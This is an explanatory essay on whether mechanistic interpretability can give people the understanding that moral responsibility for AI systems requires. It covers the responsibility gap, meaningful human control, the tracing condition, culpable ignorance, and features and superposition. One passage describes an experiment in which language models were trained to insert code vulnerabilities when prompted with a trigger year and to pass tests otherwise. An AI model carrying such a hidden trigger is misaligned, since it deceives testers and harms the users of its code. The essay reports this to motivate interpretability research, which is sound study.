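# Can mechanistic interpretability give humans the understanding that responsibility for AI requires?

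## Networks that nobody designed in detail, and the question of who is responsible

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal representations and computations to explain what causes its behaviour. Neural networks underlie most of today's leading AI systems. Engineers build them by writing a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody chooses the numbers one by one. The network often works without anyone knowing quite how. This matters to moral philosophy, where people have long asked when a person can fairly answer for what a machine does. Some philosophers think that a human can answer for an autonomous system only if some human understands it well enough. Whether mechanistic interpretability could supply that understanding is both a technical and a philosophical question.

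### What a neural network is and how training produces it

A neural network is a large mathematical function that consists of many small, similar steps. Its basic unit is the neuron, a loose imitation of a brain cell. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With three inputs:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

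The output *a* is an activation, a number that the network computes while processing an input. The weights are parameters, numbers that stay the same across inputs and determine how the network responds. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

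A language model is a neural network that computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next in a text. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words, and a program cuts the text into them before the network runs. The program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so the network runs once for each token of an answer.

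Before training, the network's parameters are random, and so is the text it produces. The training program runs the network on a piece of real text and measures how badly it predicted each next token. The usual measure, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The program uses calculus to work out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. It moves each parameter a little in that direction, then goes on to the next piece of text.

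In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy (2026) published a 200-line program that contains the full algorithm for training and running a small language model; everything else, he wrote, "is just efficiency". According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the model has a single layer and 4,192 parameters, and it trains on 32,000 names using 27 tokens (the 26 letters and one marker for where a name begins or ends). Over 1,000 training steps, the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Guessing evenly among the 27 tokens gives the starting loss, since −ln(1/27) is roughly 3.3. By the end, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 9%, up from just under 4%, which is enough to produce plausible new names.

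Anyone with some patience can check all 200 lines. None of them contains a rule of spelling, such as which letters tend to follow a *q*. Whatever the trained model has learned about names is in the 4,192 numbers, and Karpathy did not put it there. The numbers would fit on a few sheets of paper, but reading them would teach a person very little about what they do together. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, are in the same position as Karpathy at a vastly larger scale. Their models have many billions of parameters, and they train them on trillions of tokens and then train them further to act as assistants.

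*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that developers need to design only the training process to produce capabilities, and almost never understand the mechanisms that result. One of its examples is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but a small network that researchers trained on the task learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. The researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

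Researchers who have the model can record every activation and change any parameter, which no one can do with a living brain. But they lack a description of the model's computation that a person can follow.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias draws a moral conclusion from this sort of ignorance. His premise is that responsibility requires control, so we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they knew the particular facts surrounding their action and could freely choose among alternatives based on those facts.

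Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible when someone uses an ordinary machine. The manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, so an operator who switches it on can foresee the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual can be implicit, as it is with candles. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

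Nobody can write the manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adjust themselves to the traffic in the building. One day the system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so she misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation, so no one at the company could have predicted or averted this. The company also can't promise to remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. In another of his cases, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child, which neither the parents nor the maker foresaw. Matthias says nobody in these cases has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did. He calls this a responsibility gap, where a system causes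 harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive elevators without advertising the dangers, but he denies that it is to blame for the particular wait on the 34th floor. Accidents that are nobody's fault already happen, and taxes and insurance spread their cost. He is troubled that learning machines cause a growing class of such accidents.

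Matthias's argument relies on two facts about learning machines. The elevator and the dog keep learning after they are sold, so what the maker knew about them goes out of date. A neural network is also opaque, even when it is not learning. A language model whose developers fix its parameters before release does not change as the elevator does, so for such a model the argument depends mostly on opacity. Matthias states categorically that neural networks are black boxes "owing to the principles of their architecture". He writes that one can apply test patterns and watch the output, but one cannot look at the information stored inside or, "even more importantly", see what information is absent. He contrasts them with expert systems, an older kind of AI program whose rules engineers could read and, if necessary, correct.

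This was a fair description of the science in 2004, but it is a claim about what people can find out, and such claims can stop being true. If someone learned to read a network roughly as engineers read the rules of an expert system, one of the two supports for the gap would weaken.

It is less clear how much reading would be enough. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge. He argues that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help assign responsibility. This seems too severe, since some foresight short of certainty must count for something. A drug company knows the side effects of its products largely as rates, but few people think this excuses the company when a patient suffers a side effect that it knew about and did not disclose.

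### Meaningful human control

The usual name for what would close the gap comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British government assured parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control", while its military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based only on its sensors as "only a small technical step". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, objected that the assurance was too vague to rule anything out, because a human sets the mission parameters for even the most autonomous weapon, and that could loosely be called human control.

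Article 36 therefore called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and set minimum requirements for it. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. So meaningful human control required knowledge from the beginning, and starting the attack was not enough by itself.

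That November, Article 36 took the phrase to delegates of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) raised the question of when human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. The phrase caught on, partly because it became vaguer. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the control might concern a whole weapon system or only its critical functions. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later, the Geneva conference agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN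 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Philosophers have extended the idea beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat it as a relation between people and any autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, that keeps humans morally responsible for what the system does. They insist that having a human present is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on contributes to the outcome without controlling it in the relevant sense. Someone who influences the outcome may also lack control because he is not in a position to understand what the system can do. Their definition therefore includes a tracing condition, which requires that a system's actions lead back to at least one human with a suitable understanding of it.

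The law can address some of this through strict liability, under which a company may have to compensate victims for harm it caused whether or not it could have known better. But compensation doesn't settle the question of blame that Matthias raised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility typically also requires knowledge and intention, among other things, and that punishing people who lack these would be unfair and difficult to achieve in court.

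### Looking inside instead of testing from outside

By 2014, before the field had its present name, researchers were making pictures of what the parts of an image network respond to. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on vision networks. In 2021 members of that group, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models and compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could identify internal patterns in models with billions of parameters, which brought frontier models within the field's range.

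People sometimes use "mechanistic interpretability" for any inspection of a network's insides. Barez and colleagues use a stricter sense, which requires evidence about causes. A researcher who notices that some activation is high whenever the text mentions Paris must then change or delete that activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

People usually assess a model from the outside, by running it on a finite set of inputs and looking at the outputs. This is fast, takes few resources, and finds many faults, but it can't distinguish two networks that give the same answers on every test and reach them in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If every test photograph includes those fingers, such a network appears to know what a fish looks like, and only a photograph of a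 fish without a fisherman would reveal the shortcut.

A model can also behave differently under test. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt placed them in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it placed them in 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who tried only prompts set in 2023 would have passed these models. Tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot establish that it is absent, which Matthias thought was the most important thing to learn about a network, and impossible to learn. The survey lists showing that a capability is absent among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed. It also warns that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that the field's common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely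 untested.

The field has a fairly definite idea of understanding. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, *or* to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. Success at prediction would come close to providing the operating manual Matthias describes. Success at the other goals might not, since an engineer could learn to suppress one unwanted behaviour without being able to foresee the next. It is therefore an open question whether this science can give anyone a good enough grasp of a frontier model to be fairly held responsible for what the model does.

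## What a person must understand to be responsible for a system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their influential account of meaningful human control on an older theory that was not about machines. Knowing that theory makes it easier to interpret and criticise their tracing condition, which requires that some human have a suitable understanding of the system.

### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to explain when a person is responsible for an everyday action. Their theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible even if everything they do has ordinary causes. In this theory, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action, and a responsible person has *guidance control* over the action.

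A person has guidance control when the process by which she decides responds to reasons and is her own. To respond to reasons, the process must let her recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia who sees that someone in the street needs his help but cannot leave the house lacks this kind of control. She makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and she must base both beliefs on suitable evidence. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well but still lack guidance control, because the reasons are someone else's.

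Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the coin is random and chooses to rely on it anyway, so she must accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome. The example also raises some difficulty for their own view, discussed later.

They then treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. If a commander launches a drone that selects its own targets, the drone's software is part of how she decides whom to attack. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which concerns how the system behaves, and ownership becomes the tracing condition, which concerns what the people involved with it understand.

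### Tracking, and whose reasons count

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the truth if the person would have believed something different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled new photographs correctly, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property.

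A system can track a person's reasons and still be bad, because the reasons themselves may be bad. A commander who wants a military advantage might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon then tracks her reasons, and she is clearly culpable.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several later writers took tracking to mean that a system should follow people's intentions and plans, which belong with motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this can't be right if the account is to draw its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza.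 A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping.

Some writers hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. But many facts are reasons for everyone. A child in the road gives the passenger, the designer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to brake, and classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are shared in this way. When reasons are shared, tracking cannot single out who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds it most plausible to keep tracking as a requirement on the system's behaviour and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. If he is right, who is responsible depends entirely on tracing, which is the condition that requires understanding.

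### The tracing condition, clause by clause

The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility for the crash traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive.

The usual examples involve one person at two times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people and a machine. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can steer the plane by itself, and pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. A pilot should therefore check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. He can't check most of it himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the system fails through no fault of his, responsibility may trace back to them.

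Their definition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two clauses:

(a) This person understands, "or is in the position to understand", the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use.

(b) This person also realises, or is in a position to realise, that others may rightly praise or blame them for the system's effects, given their role.

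At least one human must meet both clauses, though it need not be the one at the controls. In one of their cases, the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for how anyone uses it, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training with the weapon and overestimate it. If the weapon then kills civilians whom it could not distinguish from fighters, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Between them, the programmers and commanders knew everything they needed to, but no one person had both the knowledge in clause (a) and the sense of accountability in clause (b).

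Training the commanders would have closed this gap, and so would convincing the programmers that others will rightly hold them to account. No discovery about the weapon's software would have closed it, because the programmers already understood the weapon. Mechanistic interpretability can supply only the knowledge in clause (a), however good it becomes.

The verdict on this case is less certain than it seems. The programmers are surely in a position to understand that people may blame them, since a colleague could easily point it out. If being in a position to understand is enough, they meet both clauses and there is no gap. In discussing the case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drop the lenient wording and require someone who is actually *aware* that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. Awkwardly, people could then escape responsibility by never thinking about it. Philosophers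 have made the same objection to the view that a wrongdoer is blameworthy only if she is consciously aware at the time that her act is wrong.

### What the definition leaves open

Clause (a) mentions capabilities and effects but not inner workings. A bus driver can know what her bus will do on a wet road without knowing how its fuel injection works, and on a natural reading she satisfies the clause. Perhaps someone at the factory needs to know how the fuel injection works, but the definition doesn't require it.

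Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak elsewhere of "technical and moral understanding". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), which van den Hoven co-wrote, includes technical understanding in the tracing condition itself. In its example, a person would not properly understand a thermometer if the mercury moved at random, or if she had never heard of mercury expanding and contracting. Random movement is clearly a problem because it would make the thermometer unpredictable, but it is harder to see why she must know about expansion. Many parents have read a thermometer correctly without that knowledge, and they were responsible for acting on what they read.

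The definition also does not specify how much understanding is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular battlespace, whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this in practice. Nearly everything on the list concerns what the weapon will do under given conditions, and the list sets no threshold for how much a general must understand.

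Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, writes that meaningful human control still lacks sufficiently explicit guidelines for safety-critical systems. He describes a method he and colleagues developed for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert such control. The scores can be used to compare people and designs, but somebody still has to decide what score makes it fair to blame a person.

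The definition also leaves out Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the person's views rest on suitable evidence. Suppose a company believes its model is harmless because its founder has a good feeling about it, and the belief happens to be true. Philosophers disagree about whether true belief is enough for responsibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, they tend to analyse foresight of consequences as true belief, without requiring knowledge. It is plausible that true belief is enough for blame, since a poisoner who buys real arsenic from a notorious liar has no good grounds for thinking it is arsenic but is still a murderer. It is less plausible that true belief is enough for control, because the founder could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one.

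The term *responsibility-grounding understanding* can refer to whatever understanding of a system a person must have, or be in a position to have, for others to fairly hold her responsible for what the system does.

### Four kinds of knowledge and four tests

People who say that they want to understand an AI system may have quite different things in mind. With the wolf classifier, an engineer might know:

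- *that* it does something, for instance that it labels some huskies as wolves;
- *how* it does it, by measuring how much of the background looks like snow;
- *why* it did it once, because this particular husky was standing in a snowfield;
- *what it will do next*, for instance that it will go wrong at a sled race.

These kinds of understanding often occur together, but a person can have one without another. An engineer can learn that the classifier makes mistakes by counting them, without knowing their cause. An explanation of one output may not generalise, because snow can decide how the classifier labels one photograph while the shape of the ears decides others. People can also predict well while knowing little about the mechanism, as sailors did with tide tables. But knowing how a thing works can help people predict what it will do in conditions nobody has tried. Someone who knows that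 a thermometer contains mercury can work out that it will fail at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, even if she has only used it in a mild climate.

Clause (a) is mostly about what the system can do and what it will do next. Knowledge of mechanisms matters to responsibility to the extent that it helps people know these things. Mechanistic interpretability mainly explains how a network computes something or why it gave a particular output. How well such explanations help people predict the system's behavior is an empirical question.

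The tracing condition suggests four tests for any method that is supposed to provide the understanding.

*Coverage* is the share of a system's behaviour or computation that an analysis has examined. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that "every action" of a system should be traceable to a human's understanding, so even a perfect account of a tenth of what a model does would leave no one responsible for the rest. Complete coverage is probably too much to demand, since no one has it even for a machine as familiar as a bus. But the person responsible should at least know which parts nobody has examined, and have some reason to think those parts contain nothing terrible.

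*Foresight* is the ability to predict before deployment what kinds of things the system will do and when. It comes from clause (a)'s reference to capabilities and possible effects.

*Graspability* is a requirement because a human must do the understanding. A correct billion-line description of a network does not meet this requirement unless someone can take in what matters in it. This leaves open whether one person must do this alone or a team can share the task.

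*Availability before deployment* follows from the purpose of tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that there are people who can and will act to prevent an accident, as well as to find someone to blame after one. The drunk driver is responsible because of what he knew before he drove. An explanation found a year after the harm may prevent the next one, but it can't show that anyone was in control when the harm happened.

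### The argument in premises

With these tests, the case for relying on mechanistic interpretability runs as follows.

1. A human is responsible for what an autonomous system does only if some human has responsibility-grounding understanding of it.
2. Testing a frontier model's outputs does not give anyone that understanding.
3. Mechanistic interpretability can give it.
4. A human can hold the result in mind.

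If all four premises are true, mechanistic interpretability can give people the understanding they need to be responsible for frontier models. They would still have to accept their accountability, which the programmers in the weapon case did not do. The argument also doesn't rule out other ways of gaining that understanding. Premises 2, 3 and 4 depend largely on evidence about networks, while premise 1 is a moral claim. If premise 1 is false, responsibility doesn't depend on mechanistic interpretability, though it may still be useful for safety.

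### Does responsibility need understanding?

Ordinary moral thinking gives premise 1 some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses John, who presses a button in a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch through no fault of his own, he is not to blame. Philosophers have proposed four things John might need to be aware of to be blameworthy: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives. A developer who releases a frontier model normally knows that she is releasing it and that she could hold it back, but she has difficulty knowing what the consequences will be.

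Philosophers disagree about how specifically she must foresee them. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think that a person must foresee an event of exactly the kind that occurred, so John must have believed that Mary might break her arm. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think that a more general belief is enough, such as that someone might get hurt. On the general view, premise 1 requires almost nothing, since every developer knows that AI models sometimes cause harm. On the specific view, hardly anyone could be responsible for a system that does millions of different things. Something in between seems right for tracing. Both a kettle and a missile might hurt someone, so believing only that someone might get hurt doesn't help anyone decide what to prevent. A person who knows what *kinds* of harm a system may cause, and roughly in what circumstances, can do something about them.

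The main rival to premise 1 is the view that someone who knowingly releases a system they do not understand is still responsible for that choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, the harm is sometimes a mere accident for which no one should be blamed, and in other cases someone is indirectly to blame, as the drunk driver is. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, say this blame can fall on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

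This view is stronger for frontier models than for many other cases of ignorance. Philosophers call an act by which someone leaves herself ignorant a *benighting act*. John's might have been throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. But if he didn't realise that the booklet mattered, he was ignorant then too, and we have to look for an even earlier fault. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude from this regress that blame must always go back to a moment when someone did what she believed at the time to be wrong, all things considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would excuse a great many ordinary wrongdoers.

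AI developers can't claim to be unaware of their ignorance, since researchers in their own field openly discuss how little anyone knows about what trained models have learned. They might still say that they believed release was justified on balance, and for Zimmerman and Rosen this could be an excuse. Alexander Guerrero, by contrast, argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if her uncertainty is not her fault, because we morally ought to show restraint when we don't know what harm we may do. On this view, a company could be to blame for releasing a poorly understood model even if it had studied the model as well as anyone could.

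Defenders of premise 1 can accept all this and reply that it establishes blame for recklessness, but not responsibility for what the system later does. The literature on culpable ignorance shows how wide the gap between the two might be. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes Anne, a lifeguard who left her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She missed the procedure for resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs the adult procedure, and the infant dies. Anne is to blame for leaving the class, but that leaves open whether she is also to blame for failing to save the infant.

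Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, distinguishes three answers. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, so Anne is fully to blame for both. Moderates treat it as a partial excuse. Liberals treat it as a full excuse, so she is to blame only for leaving the class. There is a good argument for the liberal view, though it sounds harsh on the child's parents. Anne's intentions were excellent when she tried to save the child, so if blame depends on a person's motives, she did nothing blameworthy at the poolside. Goodrich defends the moderate view by arguing that the wrongness of an act can make a person culpable by default, and that her motives then matter to whether she has an excuse. Judging the excuse may involve looking beyond the wrongful act itself, so the cigarette can be taken into account.

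Smith concluded in 1983 that conservatives and moderates must appeal to moral luck, the idea that how much blame a person deserves can depend on things outside her control. She now thinks that no available argument fully supports them, not even the appeal to moral luck. For example, two companies might release equally unexamined models. One model tells a user to take a fatal dose of a medicine, and by chance nobody ever asks the other such a question. A liberal would say that the companies are equally reckless and that nobody is to blame for the death beyond that recklessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman goes further and holds that even *foreseen* consequences add nothing to the blame a person incurs by deciding to do wrong.

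AI is also a harder case for the rival view than Anne's. Anne performed both acts in her story, and the dispute is over whether blame carries over from one to the other. In the AI case, the fatal advice came from a model, so even a conservative must explain why it counts as the company's doing. Ownership in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is one way to explain this.

Ownership may still be worth having when a company can be blamed for recklessness, because a single charge of recklessness covers the whole release and doesn't separate the harms the company could foresee from those nobody could. People make this distinction when they blame a drug company differently for concealing a known side effect than for testing too little. A government that only wants companies to be careful might be content with blame for recklessness alone. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni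 de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) criticises those who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem, and argues that AI can open different gaps in different forms of responsibility. If so, finding someone to blame may close one gap and leave others open.

The coin toss poses a problem for this reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person who tosses a coin is accountable for the outcome, and not merely for her decision to gamble, even though she cannot foresee how it will land. The same might seem to apply to a company that knowingly relies on an unpredictable model. The best answer is probably that the person knows the two possible outcomes and how likely each is, and she knows what will follow from each because she decided what heads and tails would mean. The company doesn't have a list of outcomes. The example therefore shows that a person can be responsible for an action she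 could not predict, provided that she knew the range of things that might happen. This supports a test that requires people to foresee the kinds of behaviour a system might produce, and counts against one that requires them to predict every output.

*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) challenges premise 1 in a different way. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, the duty to explain oneself to those one has harmed. For example, a lorry driver who takes every care but runs over a child through bad luck is not to blame, yet it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if he was not at fault and did not foresee it. Many people involved with an autonomous lorry would meet this standard, including software engineers, testers and users,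 so Kiener concludes that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap others see.

He says explicitly that answering does not require a detailed report of what happened. The driver may only need to say that he did his best and failed. Premise 1 is therefore false if "responsible" means answerable in this sense. But the driver also owes the parents reassurance, which he can give because he knows what happened on the road. A developer who has no idea why her model did something can apologise sincerely and describe the care she took, but she has little basis for telling a family that it won't happen again.

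Premise 1 is therefore most defensible as a claim about taking ownership of what a system does. A person can be to blame for releasing a system recklessly, or have a duty to answer to its victims, with much less understanding of it.

Understanding also affects blame in a way that does not depend on premise 1. Philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capacitarians hold that people can be blameworthy for what they didn't know if they should and could have known it. In one of their examples, a mother forgets the family dog in a hot car while she sorts out trouble at her children's school. She means no harm, but she could have remembered. What an AI developer *could* have known depends on the state of the science. Developers are not at fault for missing a danger inside a model if no method can find it. Once a practical method exists, a developer who doesn't use it is more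 like John ignoring a warning sign above the button. Progress in interpretability could therefore make developers responsible for more, including those who never try it. This fits clause (a), which requires only that a person be in a position to understand.

Understanding also matters in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account. They see the real problem as a *control gap*, a shortfall between the control a machine has over what it causes and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Such gaps expose people to unacceptable risks, so there is a duty to close them, and meaningful human control is one of the four means they suggest, along with safety engineering. Anyone judging whether a model's risks are acceptable must be able to foresee some of what it may do and know how much of its behaviour nobody has examined. But if the aim is acceptable risk, whether a human can follow the mechanism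 matters less, since good statistics might be enough.

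## Features: finding what a network represents

Researchers must work out what the numbers inside a network represent before they can use them to learn what it may do. The field's basic unit of representation is the feature, which is a pattern in the network's activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for a property such as a topic, a language or an intention.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that a blend of the two does not. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude anything a network has learned that people have no concept for, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold. The paper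 settles on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also apply their causal standard to features, so changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept.

### Directions in activation space

If a layer has two neurons, its activations on a given input are two numbers, and one can draw them as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The layers of a language model have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the arrow lies in a space with that many dimensions, but the geometry is the same. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions in this space. If a text is in French and about Paris, the arrow is roughly the sum of a French arrow and a Paris arrow, and each is longer when its property is more strongly present:

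x ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is the direction of one feature (an arrow of length 1), and each *s* is how strongly that feature is active. Multiplying each number in *d* by the matching number in *x* and adding up the results gives the dot product, *d·x*, which is the reading of that feature's strength.

Some of the best-known evidence that features are directions is older than today's language models. Researchers who turned words into lists of numbers found that the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron's weighted sum is a dot product, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

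The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the weak version is supported by researchers' success at reading and steering models along single directions, but the strong version is false for at least some models. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports concepts that form curved shapes in models of up to about 32 billion parameters. The days of the week, for example, fit a circle more naturally than a line, because Sunday leads back to Monday. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that methods designed for single directions can still find local pieces of such shapes. But a person who sees only the pieces may not recognise the shape they form.

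### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

A few neurons each stand for one thing, but more often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples. One, in an image network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

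The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features overlap and interfere. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is cos 120°, or −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5.

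| Features active at strength 1 | Activations of the two neurons | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, it reads 1 and the others read −0.5. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads only 0.5, because each cancels half of the other. When all three are active, they cancel completely, so the result is the same as for an input with none of them.

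So the arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. At least one is then active on about 3% of inputs, and two or more on about 0.03%, so when any feature is active, the readings are wrong only about 1% of the time. If each were active on half of all inputs, that error rate would be more than 50%. Most properties of text are rare. Few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and hardly any of those also contain buggy code.

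In the same arrangement, the features cannot be identified by inspecting the neurons one at a time. The first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so it does not distinguish features 2 and 3. An activation of 0.5 could mean that feature 1 is present at half strength, or that features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength. The second neuron does not respond to feature 1, and its activation rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3. Rotating the directions would not help, since three directions cannot line up with two axes. Someone who knew the directions could read the features quite well, but inspecting individual neurons does not reveal those directions.

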